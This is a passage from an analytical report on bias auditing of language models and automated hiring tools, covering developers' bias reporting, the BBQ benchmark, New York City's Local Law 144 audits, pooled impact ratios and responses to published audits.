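Reporting on bias declined, while reporting on unequal performance showed no clear trend. Reuel and colleagues also found declines in bias reporting across successive releases from the same developer, so newcomers reporting less than established companies would not fully explain the lower average. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar declines.

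The decline may not have continued. The average for bias rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. That figure comes from only 11 releases, so one or two detailed reports could account for much of the rise.

Commercial developers reported slightly more about bias than other types did, and academic ones reported the most about unequal performance.

| Type of developer | Reports | Bias | Unequal performance |
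|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 155 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Non-profit | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Academia | 8 | 0.38 | 1.62 |
| Government | 11 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

With so few reports outside industry, these averages are unreliable. The study's statistical model showed no clear difference in bias reporting between types of developer, or between open and closed models. Individual companies differed much more. Google averaged 2.00 for bias, Cohere 1.83, Meta 1.50, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22, while Mistral averaged 0.27. Alibaba, with ten releases, and xAI, with three, both scored zero. Mistral and Alibaba scored higher on unequal performance, at 1.36 and 1.40. This may be because that category includes results broken down by language, which companies that sell multilingual models have a commercial reason to publish.

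Outside researchers can fill many of the gaps in developers' reporting on bias, since they need only a model's outputs. However, they tend to choose popular models. The study found 29 outside bias evaluations of Anthropic's models and 27 of Google's, but none of the six releases from Ai2, an American non-profit. A business that chooses a less popular model may find no bias evaluation from anyone.

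### Why developers leave bias out

One interviewee, who works on model design at a company, told Reuel and colleagues that bias wasn't a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The interviewee added that evaluations often run only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or are legally required. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more directly than bias does. The researcher also thought that bias depends too much on context for existing evaluations to capture. An interviewee from a non-profit mentioned a lack of research staff.

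These answers suggest reasons but can't show how common each one is. The interviewers recruited participants through their own contacts, and only five of the ten worked for companies.

Meanwhile, some developers were publishing tests of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness "the lens" through which the company trains and evaluates its model for bias. Fortune (2025) reported the scores from Anthropic's test: 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Fortune also linked political bias to the Trump administration's procurement rules and to the business risk of complaints about bias. According to Fox News, OpenAI's own report on political bias described a significant reduction in GPT-5.

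A customer could easily misread an even-handedness score, which measures how a model treats political opinions and doesn't cover its treatment of older or disabled applicants. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness, but none of xAI's three release reports in the study included a bias evaluation.

### Tracing the count of 4,140 papers

Reuel and colleagues treat bias as one category, so their study doesn't show which axes developers tested. Reviews of research papers give some idea of which axes outside researchers cover.

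*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026), the paper on the persona audit, reports that among 4,140 papers "related to bias and stereotypes", 54.1 per cent concern gender and 25.8 per cent race. The count comes from Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025), who searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing papers, by keyword for *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*.

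Davani and colleagues' original claim is weaker than the repeated one: of the 4,140 papers that mention stereotypes, 54.1 per cent mention gender stereotypes. A translation paper with one sentence on gender stereotypes could count, even if it tested nothing. Davani and colleagues present the search as part of a "reflective exercise" and refer readers elsewhere for comprehensive surveys. The figure is a rough measure of what researchers write about, not the share of bias audits that cover gender.

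Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, selected papers more strictly. They screened 727 papers from four major publishers and conferences over ten years and reviewed the 189 that studied bias in AI systems.

| Axis | Share of 4,140 papers that mention it (Davani and colleagues) | Share of 189 papers that study it (Ghosh and Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 54.1% | 79.9% |
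| Race or ethnicity | 25.8% | 30.2% |
| Age | Below 16.4% | 20.6% |
| Religion | – | 19.1% |
| Nationality (first count also includes region) | 16.4% | 13.2% |

The second count is better evidence about research, though it isn't exact. For two of the four sources, Ghosh and Wilson considered only the first 250 search results from Google Scholar, so Google Scholar's ranking influenced which papers they saw. Gender is by far the most common axis in both counts. About a fifth of the 189 papers studied the association between gender and occupation.

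Ghosh and Wilson also found that 82 per cent of the papers never defined bias beyond a mathematical measure. More than half of those papers were published after Blodgett and colleagues criticised the same practice in 2020.

Other surveys also point to a focus on gender, but they don't establish how much more attention it receives than other axes. *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that gender bias was "overwhelmingly prevalent" among 139 papers. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) covered 304 papers, and *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) covered 79. The gender survey searched more sources, so these counts don't show that gender had received four times as much attention as race.

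### Axes and places that tests seldom cover

Research on even the popular axes has gaps. Davani and colleagues note that most work on gender assumes two genders and most work on race reflects Western history. Disability and socio-economic status get less coverage, and most stereotype collections come from the West and use Western annotators.

An auditor can't fix this just by translating an American test. Davani and colleagues point out that anti-Black stereotypes common in the United States aren't as common in South Asia. Some stereotypes also depend on words that matter in only one language, and a test built on American racial categories leaves out caste. A Hindi translation could therefore show that a model rarely repeats American stereotypes in Hindi but miss the ones Hindi speakers would recognise.

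Two projects collected stereotypes more widely. Jha, Davani and colleagues covered identity groups from 178 countries in *SeeGULL* and asked people both in each region and in North America to judge the results. Stereotypes about the same group differed between the region and North America. *Building Stereotype Evaluation Resources with Community Engagement* describes a collection made with communities in India to cover axes of disparity found only there. Auditors can use both collections to build tests, but a list of stereotypes doesn't show how any model behaves. *SeeGULL* also covers more groups only in English.

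Unlike most audits, the persona audit included sexual orientation and social class. But Cao and colleagues tested only models from the United States and Europe, and only in English. Developers' reports cover intersections even less often, and Reuel and colleagues warn that a combined performance figure can hide harm to intersectional groups.

### System cards from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists three tests under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Only BBQ tests for demographic bias. It takes up about three of the card's more than 200 pages, and the card's summary includes no BBQ results.

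BBQ (Parrish et al., 2022) covers far more axes than most audits. Its nine axes are age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, class and sexual orientation. It also covers two intersections, race with gender and race with class.

The test consists of multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. A typical question might say that a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old were at a phone shop and ask which of them had forgotten a password. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A second version adds facts that settle the question. For the ambiguous version, the bias score is:

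bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of wrong answers that follow the stereotype − 1)

A model that gets 950 of 1,000 ambiguous questions right, with 40 of its 50 errors following the stereotype, has a bias score of 0.05 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.03. A model that gets only 500 right, with 265 of its 500 errors following the stereotype, has the same score: 0.5 × (2 × 0.53 − 1) = 0.03. The first model rarely errs, but its errors usually follow the stereotype, while the second errs half the time and its errors are split almost evenly. A reader needs both accuracy and the bias score for each axis to tell such models apart.

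A good BBQ result is also weak evidence of low bias in open-ended writing, because a model can learn to answer "not enough information" and still produce skewed job advertisements. BBQ's questions are public, so developers' training data may include them.

Anthropic listed the same three tests in a system card from June 2026. Repeating a test allows comparison between models if the questions and settings stay the same. Customers also need to know which version Anthropic tested. It ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, but most customers use the general release, Fable 5.1, which has the same weights and extra safeguards. Those safeguards target areas such as biology and hacking, so they probably have little effect on BBQ results.

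OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) begins with seven main safety findings, none of which concerns demographic bias. Its image tests include a hate category, but they measure whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests. A model could pass them by refusing every hateful request and still rate equally qualified applicants differently based on their demographic group.

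The card is more useful as an example of how to compare models. OpenAI gives results for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beside those for the new ones, so readers can compare them with some confidence. It warns that readers generally shouldn't compare these results with scores in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test data change. It also cautions that figures for an older model may come from a later version of that model.

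OpenAI's most substantial published work on demographic bias is its 2024 study of users' names in ChatGPT. The study used ordinary requests, which are more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but it covered only English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The automated judge also agreed with human raters less often about race than about gender, so the racial results are less certain.

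OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety doesn't mention a newer version of the names study. The 2024 results describe models several generations older, so they can't substitute for one. Late publication was already a problem then. Reuel and colleagues note that OpenAI's first fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model's release, when many customers had long since chosen it.

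### What a usable report contains

A reader should be able to tell what the auditor tested, how certain each result is and whether it still applies. The following table uses invented results to show how the retail chain might report its full audit.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates | 2–4 November 2026 |
| Model | Dated identifier requested, plus the model name and configuration code in the responses |
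| Task and prompts | 12,000 job advertisements, with all prompts and settings attached |
| Groups and signals | Three genders and two disability conditions, stated in the brief; two ages, stated as 29 and 61; two ethnic groups, signalled by surname |
| Scoring | A second model, checked against human scores for 200 advertisements |
| Standard | Investigate any gap above d = 0.10 |
| Result for age | Lower authority scores when the departing employee is 61: d = 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.19 |
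| Change since last audit | Gap up by 0.06, interval 0.01 to 0.11, with the same prompts |
| Not tested | Religion, caste, class, sexual orientation, disabilities other than wheelchair use, languages other than English |

The report would need a result for every axis, including those with no detectable gap, because otherwise readers might see only the most striking findings. The confidence interval matters most when the gap is close to zero. An interval from −0.04 to 0.04 is good evidence that any gap is small, while one from −0.30 to 0.30 means the audit had too little data to tell whether the gap is small or large.

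Developers leave out the last row, though it may be the easiest to write. Reuel and colleagues decided in advance how to score an open statement that a report had no evaluation in a category, but they never found one. A customer who finds nothing about disability in a card can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and kept the result private.

Reports that count stereotypes also need to include who judged something to be a stereotype, and where. Davani and colleagues recommend recording the group that holds a belief, that group's social context, and the group the belief is about. They also recommend recording the date, because stereotypes change.

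Errors should remain visible after a correction. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of its card, so a customer who relied on earlier figures can see what changed. For example, the log shows that OpenAI revised some health-test results on 22 September because of a faulty setup.

### One summary score or several

Cao and colleagues argue for simple scores. Someone choosing a model for a marketing team may not have time to interpret 16 measures of association, and a score with a label such as "high" lets them compare models quickly. A regulator or developer can also set a limit on a score. Cao and colleagues suggest requiring a model to score below a threshold, such as 1.0 on their scale, before release. They also suggest that model cards show how each score has changed since the previous version.

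Applying the threshold to an average across axes can hide a problem on one axis. The highest average among the 12 models they tested was 0.969, so every model would pass. GPT-5 would pass with 0.950, even though its average for ethnicity was 1.06. Applying the threshold to each axis separately would have flagged GPT-5 for ethnicity.

An average also depends on which axes it includes and how much each one counts. If a model has a gap of 0.1 on each of three axes and 0.5 on disability, its average is 0.2. A developer who stopped testing for disability would halve that to 0.1 without changing the model. If gaps can be positive or negative, a preference for women can cancel out a preference for younger people in the average, even though both disadvantage older men.

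Reporting the worst axis instead of the average avoids these two calculations, but it can make a more thorough audit look worse, because an auditor who tests 20 axes is more likely to find a large gap by chance than one who tests two. Auditors could put the largest gap in the headline, with its confidence interval and the number of axes tested, and put the full table directly below. A customer who reads only the headline would then see the most serious known problem, and one who employs many disabled people could look up the disability results in the table.

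## New York City's compulsory yearly audits of hiring tools

Developers choose which bias tests to publish, but New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools for bias every year and to post the results. The city has enforced this requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial systems.

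### Which tools count

The detailed rules, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), cover software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a "simplified output" about a person, such as a score, a tag, a recommendation or a place in a ranking. They apply only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters.

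Whether the law covers a tool therefore depends on how an employer uses it. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs. One rejects everybody who scores below 60, while the other gives the score the same weight as an interview grade. Only the first company needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether it needs one, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

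A model that only writes job advertisements almost certainly falls outside the law. Under the rules, a "candidate" is someone who has already applied, and to "screen" means to determine whether a candidate should advance. An advertisement comes before any applications, and its text doesn't score or rank anyone. The retail chain in the monitoring example would have no duty under this law to test its advertisements.

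If an employer asks a chatbot to rate CVs from 1 to 10 and gives the rating enough weight, the law probably applies. It is less clear whether the law covers CV summaries, because the rules exempt tools that merely transcribe or translate text but don't mention summaries. A recruiter who reads only a model's summary may depend on the model as heavily as one who reads only its score.

### What an audit must contain

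The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit must report impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

If a tool selects people, the ratios compare selection rates. If it scores them, the ratios compare "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. That median may be far from the cut-off an employer uses. For two equal-sized groups and an effect size (d) of 0.25, the ratio at the median is 0.82. A strict cut-off would produce a much lower ratio, which the audit doesn't have to include.

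Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with that result could post it and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

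Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but it affects the same small groups every time. In the city's CV-screening example, an auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8, because it belongs to a group with 0.7 per cent of the applicants. The auditor would have to justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could calculate the missing ratio.

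An audit normally has to use records of how the tool treated real applicants. These records can come from many employers, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on a shared audit only if it contributed its own data. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data and explain where it came from.

If a vendor replaces the model inside a tool, the rules don't require a new audit before the year is up, even though the last audit's evidence may be out of date. The next audit could also pool decisions from the old and new models, which would hide each model's own ratios.

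The employer must post the following on the employment section of its website:

- the date of the audit, and the source of the data
- the number of applicants in each group, with their selection or scoring rates and impact ratios
- the number of people whose sex or race was unknown
- the date when the employer started using the tool.

Employers must keep this information posted for six months after they last use the tool. They must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using such a tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but employers don't have to offer one.

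Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. They put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on one violation every day at the top rate, and note that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more.

The audits don't have to cover age, disability, pregnancy, religion or sexual orientation, and the city's examples include only two sexes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes the absence of age, disability and pregnancy partly to industry lobbying. A hiring tool that preferred candidates without a disability, as the models in Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment did, could therefore have impact ratios of 1.0 for every group the law covers.

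### Few employers have posted an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits as a job seeker would. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to candidates. The study took place about five months after the law took effect, so some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

These numbers don't show what share of employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell which employers without a posted audit were required to post one. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

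Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a longer search. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. They cite an industry estimate that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, so the gap between the two figures is at most weak evidence of non-compliance.

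The city keeps no public collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, overwriting the earlier results. In these cases, readers can compare a tool's audits across years to see whether it became fairer only if someone saved copies of the earlier ones.

The results that employers did post were mostly favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct audit reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96 per cent were above 0.8. These figures are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers have so much control over which results are published. An employer with a poor result has good reason to conclude that the law does not cover its tool, or to risk a modest fine by not posting.

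Missing data also makes the ratios less reliable. The city's CV-screening example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. Its ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, based on 170 selected out of 390. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the true rate would be 170 out of 412 and the ratio would fall just below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make this difference in real audits. The rules require audits to report the number of unknowns, but not to calculate how much they could change the result.

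Auditors also have to make many decisions themselves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, or how to interpret the evidence. One published audit, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), describes the auditor's task as giving an opinion on the company's own assertions about its bias testing, and notes that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. Audits under the same law may therefore involve quite different amounts of checking.

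### Weak enforcement and a change of approach in 2026

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has relied largely on complaints to enforce the law. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that didn't get an audit, post a summary or give notice. But applicants who get no notice may not know that a tool assessed them, so the worst breaches are among the least likely to lead to complaints.

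Vilda Vera Mayuga, DCWP's commissioner at the time, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department hadn't received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the department wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources. She described the department's approach as "education-first".

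In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where DCWP had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

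The 17 cases were only potential breaches, because confirming a breach requires knowing how much weight the employer gives to a tool's output. Still, the difference between 17 and one is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain. DCWP agreed to adopt most of the review's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

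DCWP changed direction in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine wants to use existing laws to regulate AI. The department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

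Extra staff will help only if they can find out how companies use their hiring tools. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 doesn't give DCWP the power to investigate proactively, but WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If DCWP can use subpoenas to enforce this law, it could require an employer to show how recruiters use a score, which would settle many cases of null compliance.

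The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but it doesn't change the yearly audits.

### How a pooled ratio can hide a biased job

Vendors sell the same kind of tool to many employers, and the city's example of a CV-screening audit uses data that a vendor collected from several of them. Combining applicants from different jobs can hide differences between groups that go in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for each of two jobs.

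| | Group X passes | Group Y passes | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30% | 50% | 0.60, for group X |
| Job 2 | 70% | 50% | 0.71, for group Y |
| Both jobs together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

An audit of the pooled data would report perfect equality, although both jobs fail a four-fifths standard.

Pooling can also create a gap between groups when none exists within any job. Suppose one job accepts 60 per cent of applicants from each group and another accepts 20 per cent. Of the 100 people in each group, 80 from Y and 20 from X apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second. Then 52 people from Y are accepted but only 28 from X, which gives a pooled ratio of 0.54.

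*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested how much pooling matters in practice, using about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

The algorithms used applicants' results from short online games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose results looked more like the employees'. Applicants it did not recommend were unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

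The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. They included a racial group's result for a position only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
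| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every group passes comfortably when all the positions are pooled. Yet 25.87 per cent of applications from Black applicants (39,986) went to positions with adverse impact against them. For Asian applicants the figure was 14.74 per cent (115,317). If each group had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

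The problem persisted when Bommasani and colleagues grouped similar jobs into broad occupations such as management or sales. The pooled ratios were still above 0.8 except for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering.

Testing before use hadn't prevented these disparities either. pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model it built, and its researchers had reported no worrying differences in pooled results. A model can pass a bias test on the vendor's data and still produce a gap between demographic groups applying for a particular job.

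About 60 per cent of applicants had no race recorded. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the problem, partly because they had to leave out positions with too little data. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't. The study also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it doesn't show that the employers broke the law. Because the data end before enforcement of Local Law 144 began, they can't show whether the law has made a difference.

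The effect may differ in size for language models that read CVs, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same for any tool. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. They point out that the city's guidance doesn't address the issue and that its example appears to merge data across both jobs and employers.

Separate results bring back the problem of small samples. If 50 people from each of two groups apply for a job and both groups have a true pass rate of 58 per cent, chance alone will push one group's ratio below 0.8 about one time in five. An audit of 100 small jobs would therefore produce many ratios below 0.8 even if the tool were fair. The auditor could publish the pooled ratio and the number of jobs where a group's ratio was below 0.8 by more than chance would explain. Large jobs could also have their own rows.

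Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4 per cent of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to reduce the chance of rejection everywhere to below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Employers who use the same vendor could repeatedly reject the same individuals while every demographic group passes at an equal rate, which no impact ratio would show.

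### Duties to audit or monitor elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act relies on monitoring instead of a yearly calculation. Providers of "high-risk" systems must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and employers that use one must monitor its operation. In principle this could catch a change of model much sooner than New York's yearly audit, but the Act doesn't require impact ratios or make employers post them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for hiring systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

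The Act's high-risk category also covers an earlier stage of hiring. Bommasani and colleagues quote it as including systems for recruitment, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements" and to filter applications or evaluate candidates. Placing an advertisement means choosing who sees it, so a model that only drafts the text isn't clearly included, though one could argue from the words "in particular" that it is.

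California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing ban on discrimination to automated systems, so they cover age and disability as well as race and sex. They don't require an audit, but an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can count as evidence if someone brings a claim. This gives employers a reason to test more axes than New York requires, though applicants may never see the results. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the rules facing employers there as increasingly complex.

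Colorado's 2024 AI law required employers to assess a high-risk system every year and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. A similar rule would fill the gap in New York's law when a vendor replaces a model between audits, provided the employer learns about the replacement.

### Objections from employers and civil rights groups

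Employers' lawyers complain about the number of different rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026) list New York City's law beside an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act. Since January 2026, the amendment has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice. A company that hires in several states may need different tests, notices and records for the same tool. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) attributes this patchwork to the lack of comprehensive national legislation.

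Employers can also object that publishing their audit figures, as Local Law 144 requires, may leave them worse off than staying silent. Someone could use the figures against them in a discrimination case, and Wright and colleagues found no federal guidance that would protect an employer for having published them. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's model or training data. The law still puts the whole duty on the employer, because the city has no authority over developers based elsewhere.

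Civil rights groups object that the law demands too little. In the *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*, Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union told DCWP that the law "falls far short" of comprehensive protection and urged the department to strengthen the proposed rules. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, conclude that the audits it requires are inadequate for evaluating bias. They also worry that employers and vendors present an audit as proof that a tool is fair, even though it covers only race and sex and may leave out many applicants.

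The evidence supports the civil rights groups on coverage. The employers' point about liability is also strong, and it helps explain why so few audits have appeared. Protecting employers from liability for what an audit reveals would probably lead more of them to publish audits, but it would weaken the case of an applicant whom the tool had harmed. Gerchick and colleagues' proposals to collect audits centrally, standardize their format and preserve old ones avoid that conflict. They would place little burden on employers and let outsiders follow a tool's results from year to year.

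## What was done after results were published

The best evidence that a published audit can change a commercial product comes from face analysis, not language models. In May 2017, the Gender Shades study tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and it named the companies. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named.

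### Testing the named companies again

Both rounds used the same photographs of members of parliament, 44.6 per cent of them women and 46.4 per cent darker-skinned. The error rate is the share of detected faces to which a service assigned the wrong gender. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups (darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men).

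| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

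Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. The rate for lighter-skinned men was already close to zero and fell by at most 0.3 points.

Amazon and Kairos are not a proper control group because they have no 2017 result. If both had started with a gap of 45 points, they would also have improved a lot without anyone naming them. The researchers also didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit. The 2018 figures do show that large gaps still existed elsewhere in the industry after the named companies had reduced theirs.

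The companies' own statements and release dates are better evidence of what caused the improvements. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and all three companies it named released new versions within about seven months of hearing about the results. They might have improved their products anyway, but the audit probably led them to do it sooner.

A lower error rate on one set of photographs could also mean that a company had tuned its software to that set. This is less likely because the researchers hadn't shared the photographs with any company by the time of the second test. However, the first paper contained enough detail for someone to rebuild the collection, and IBM built its own version. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97 per cent that Buolamwini and Raji measured, but it counted only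 the answers in which its software was more than 99 per cent confident.

### Three replies from language model developers

Audits of language models have had less visible results. In the three cases below, the developer's reply announced no fix.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) swapped the gender in the case notes of 617 older people receiving social care in England and compared about 29,600 pairs of summaries that language models wrote from them. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often about men, so a woman with the same needs could appear to need less help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Google told the Guardian that its teams would examine the findings, and pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third, which should perform better, was already available. Google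 gave no results for the newer model on this test, and no one else appears to have published any.

Most audits leave out caste. For MIT Technology Review, Christopher (2025) gave GPT-5 sentences with a missing word and asked it to choose between "Brahmin" and "Dalit". GPT-5 chose the stereotypical answer about three-quarters of the time. OpenAI didn't answer questions about the findings. The sentences came from a 2023 collection whose creators had already found caste stereotypes in GPT-3.5, so the problem had been public for two years and several generations of models. No repeat of the test on GPT-6 seems to have been published.

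The third case concerns hiring. Yin, Alba and Nicoletti (2024) of Bloomberg had GPT-3.5 rank CVs with equal qualifications for real job openings, and found that it was least likely to put candidates with distinctively Black names first for a financial analyst post. OpenAI replied that results from an unmodified model may not reflect how customers use it, since businesses often take their own steps to reduce bias. Later hiring audits found different patterns in newer models, but they used different CVs and instructions, so they don't count as re-tests.

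When a developer responds to an audit by saying it has a newer model, that model may well be better. The developer could test this before replying, and so could the auditor. A test with 12,000 texts would cost about $79 at the prices in the retail chain's monitoring programme.

The face-analysis companies also had an easier decision, because each photograph in the test had a correct answer and reducing errors for darker-skinned women made the whole product more accurate. A CV rating has no correct answer, so a developer that changes how its model rates applicants can't easily prove that the new ratings are better.

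### From a finding to a fix

Gender Shades sent the companies its paper, without their names in it, on 19 December 2017 and published the results in February 2018. Computer security researchers do much the same when they find a flaw, so that the vendor can repair it before attackers hear of it. For a language model, private notice also lets the developer check whether the auditor made a mistake. However, the developer might correct the model's responses to the exact prompts it received and little else. An auditor can guard against this by withholding some prompts for the re-test.

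Most outside researchers who find a flaw have no obvious person to notify. To solve this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a three-part system of public flaw reports: a standard reporting form; disclosure programmes at AI providers that accept more than security bugs and protect good-faith researchers from legal action; and a shared centre that passes each report on to every company it may concern. The shared centre suits bias well, because a skew in one developer's model often appears in others.

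Bias is harder to report than a security flaw, which a single example can often demonstrate. One job advertisement that calls for a "young and dynamic" team proves very little. A useful bias report would need as much detail as the retail chain's audit report, and the developer would have to rerun thousands of prompts to confirm it.

A business that uses a model can act on bias without waiting for the developer. If the retail chain found that its advertisements changed with the age of the departing employee, it could delete that employee's details from each brief before giving it to the model. It could also fine-tune a model on better examples, or switch to another one after auditing it. Switching without an audit could make the bias worse. In Facchini's start-up test, replacing DeepSeek V3.1 with V4 Pro would have more than doubled the funding gap between graduates of elite and other universities.

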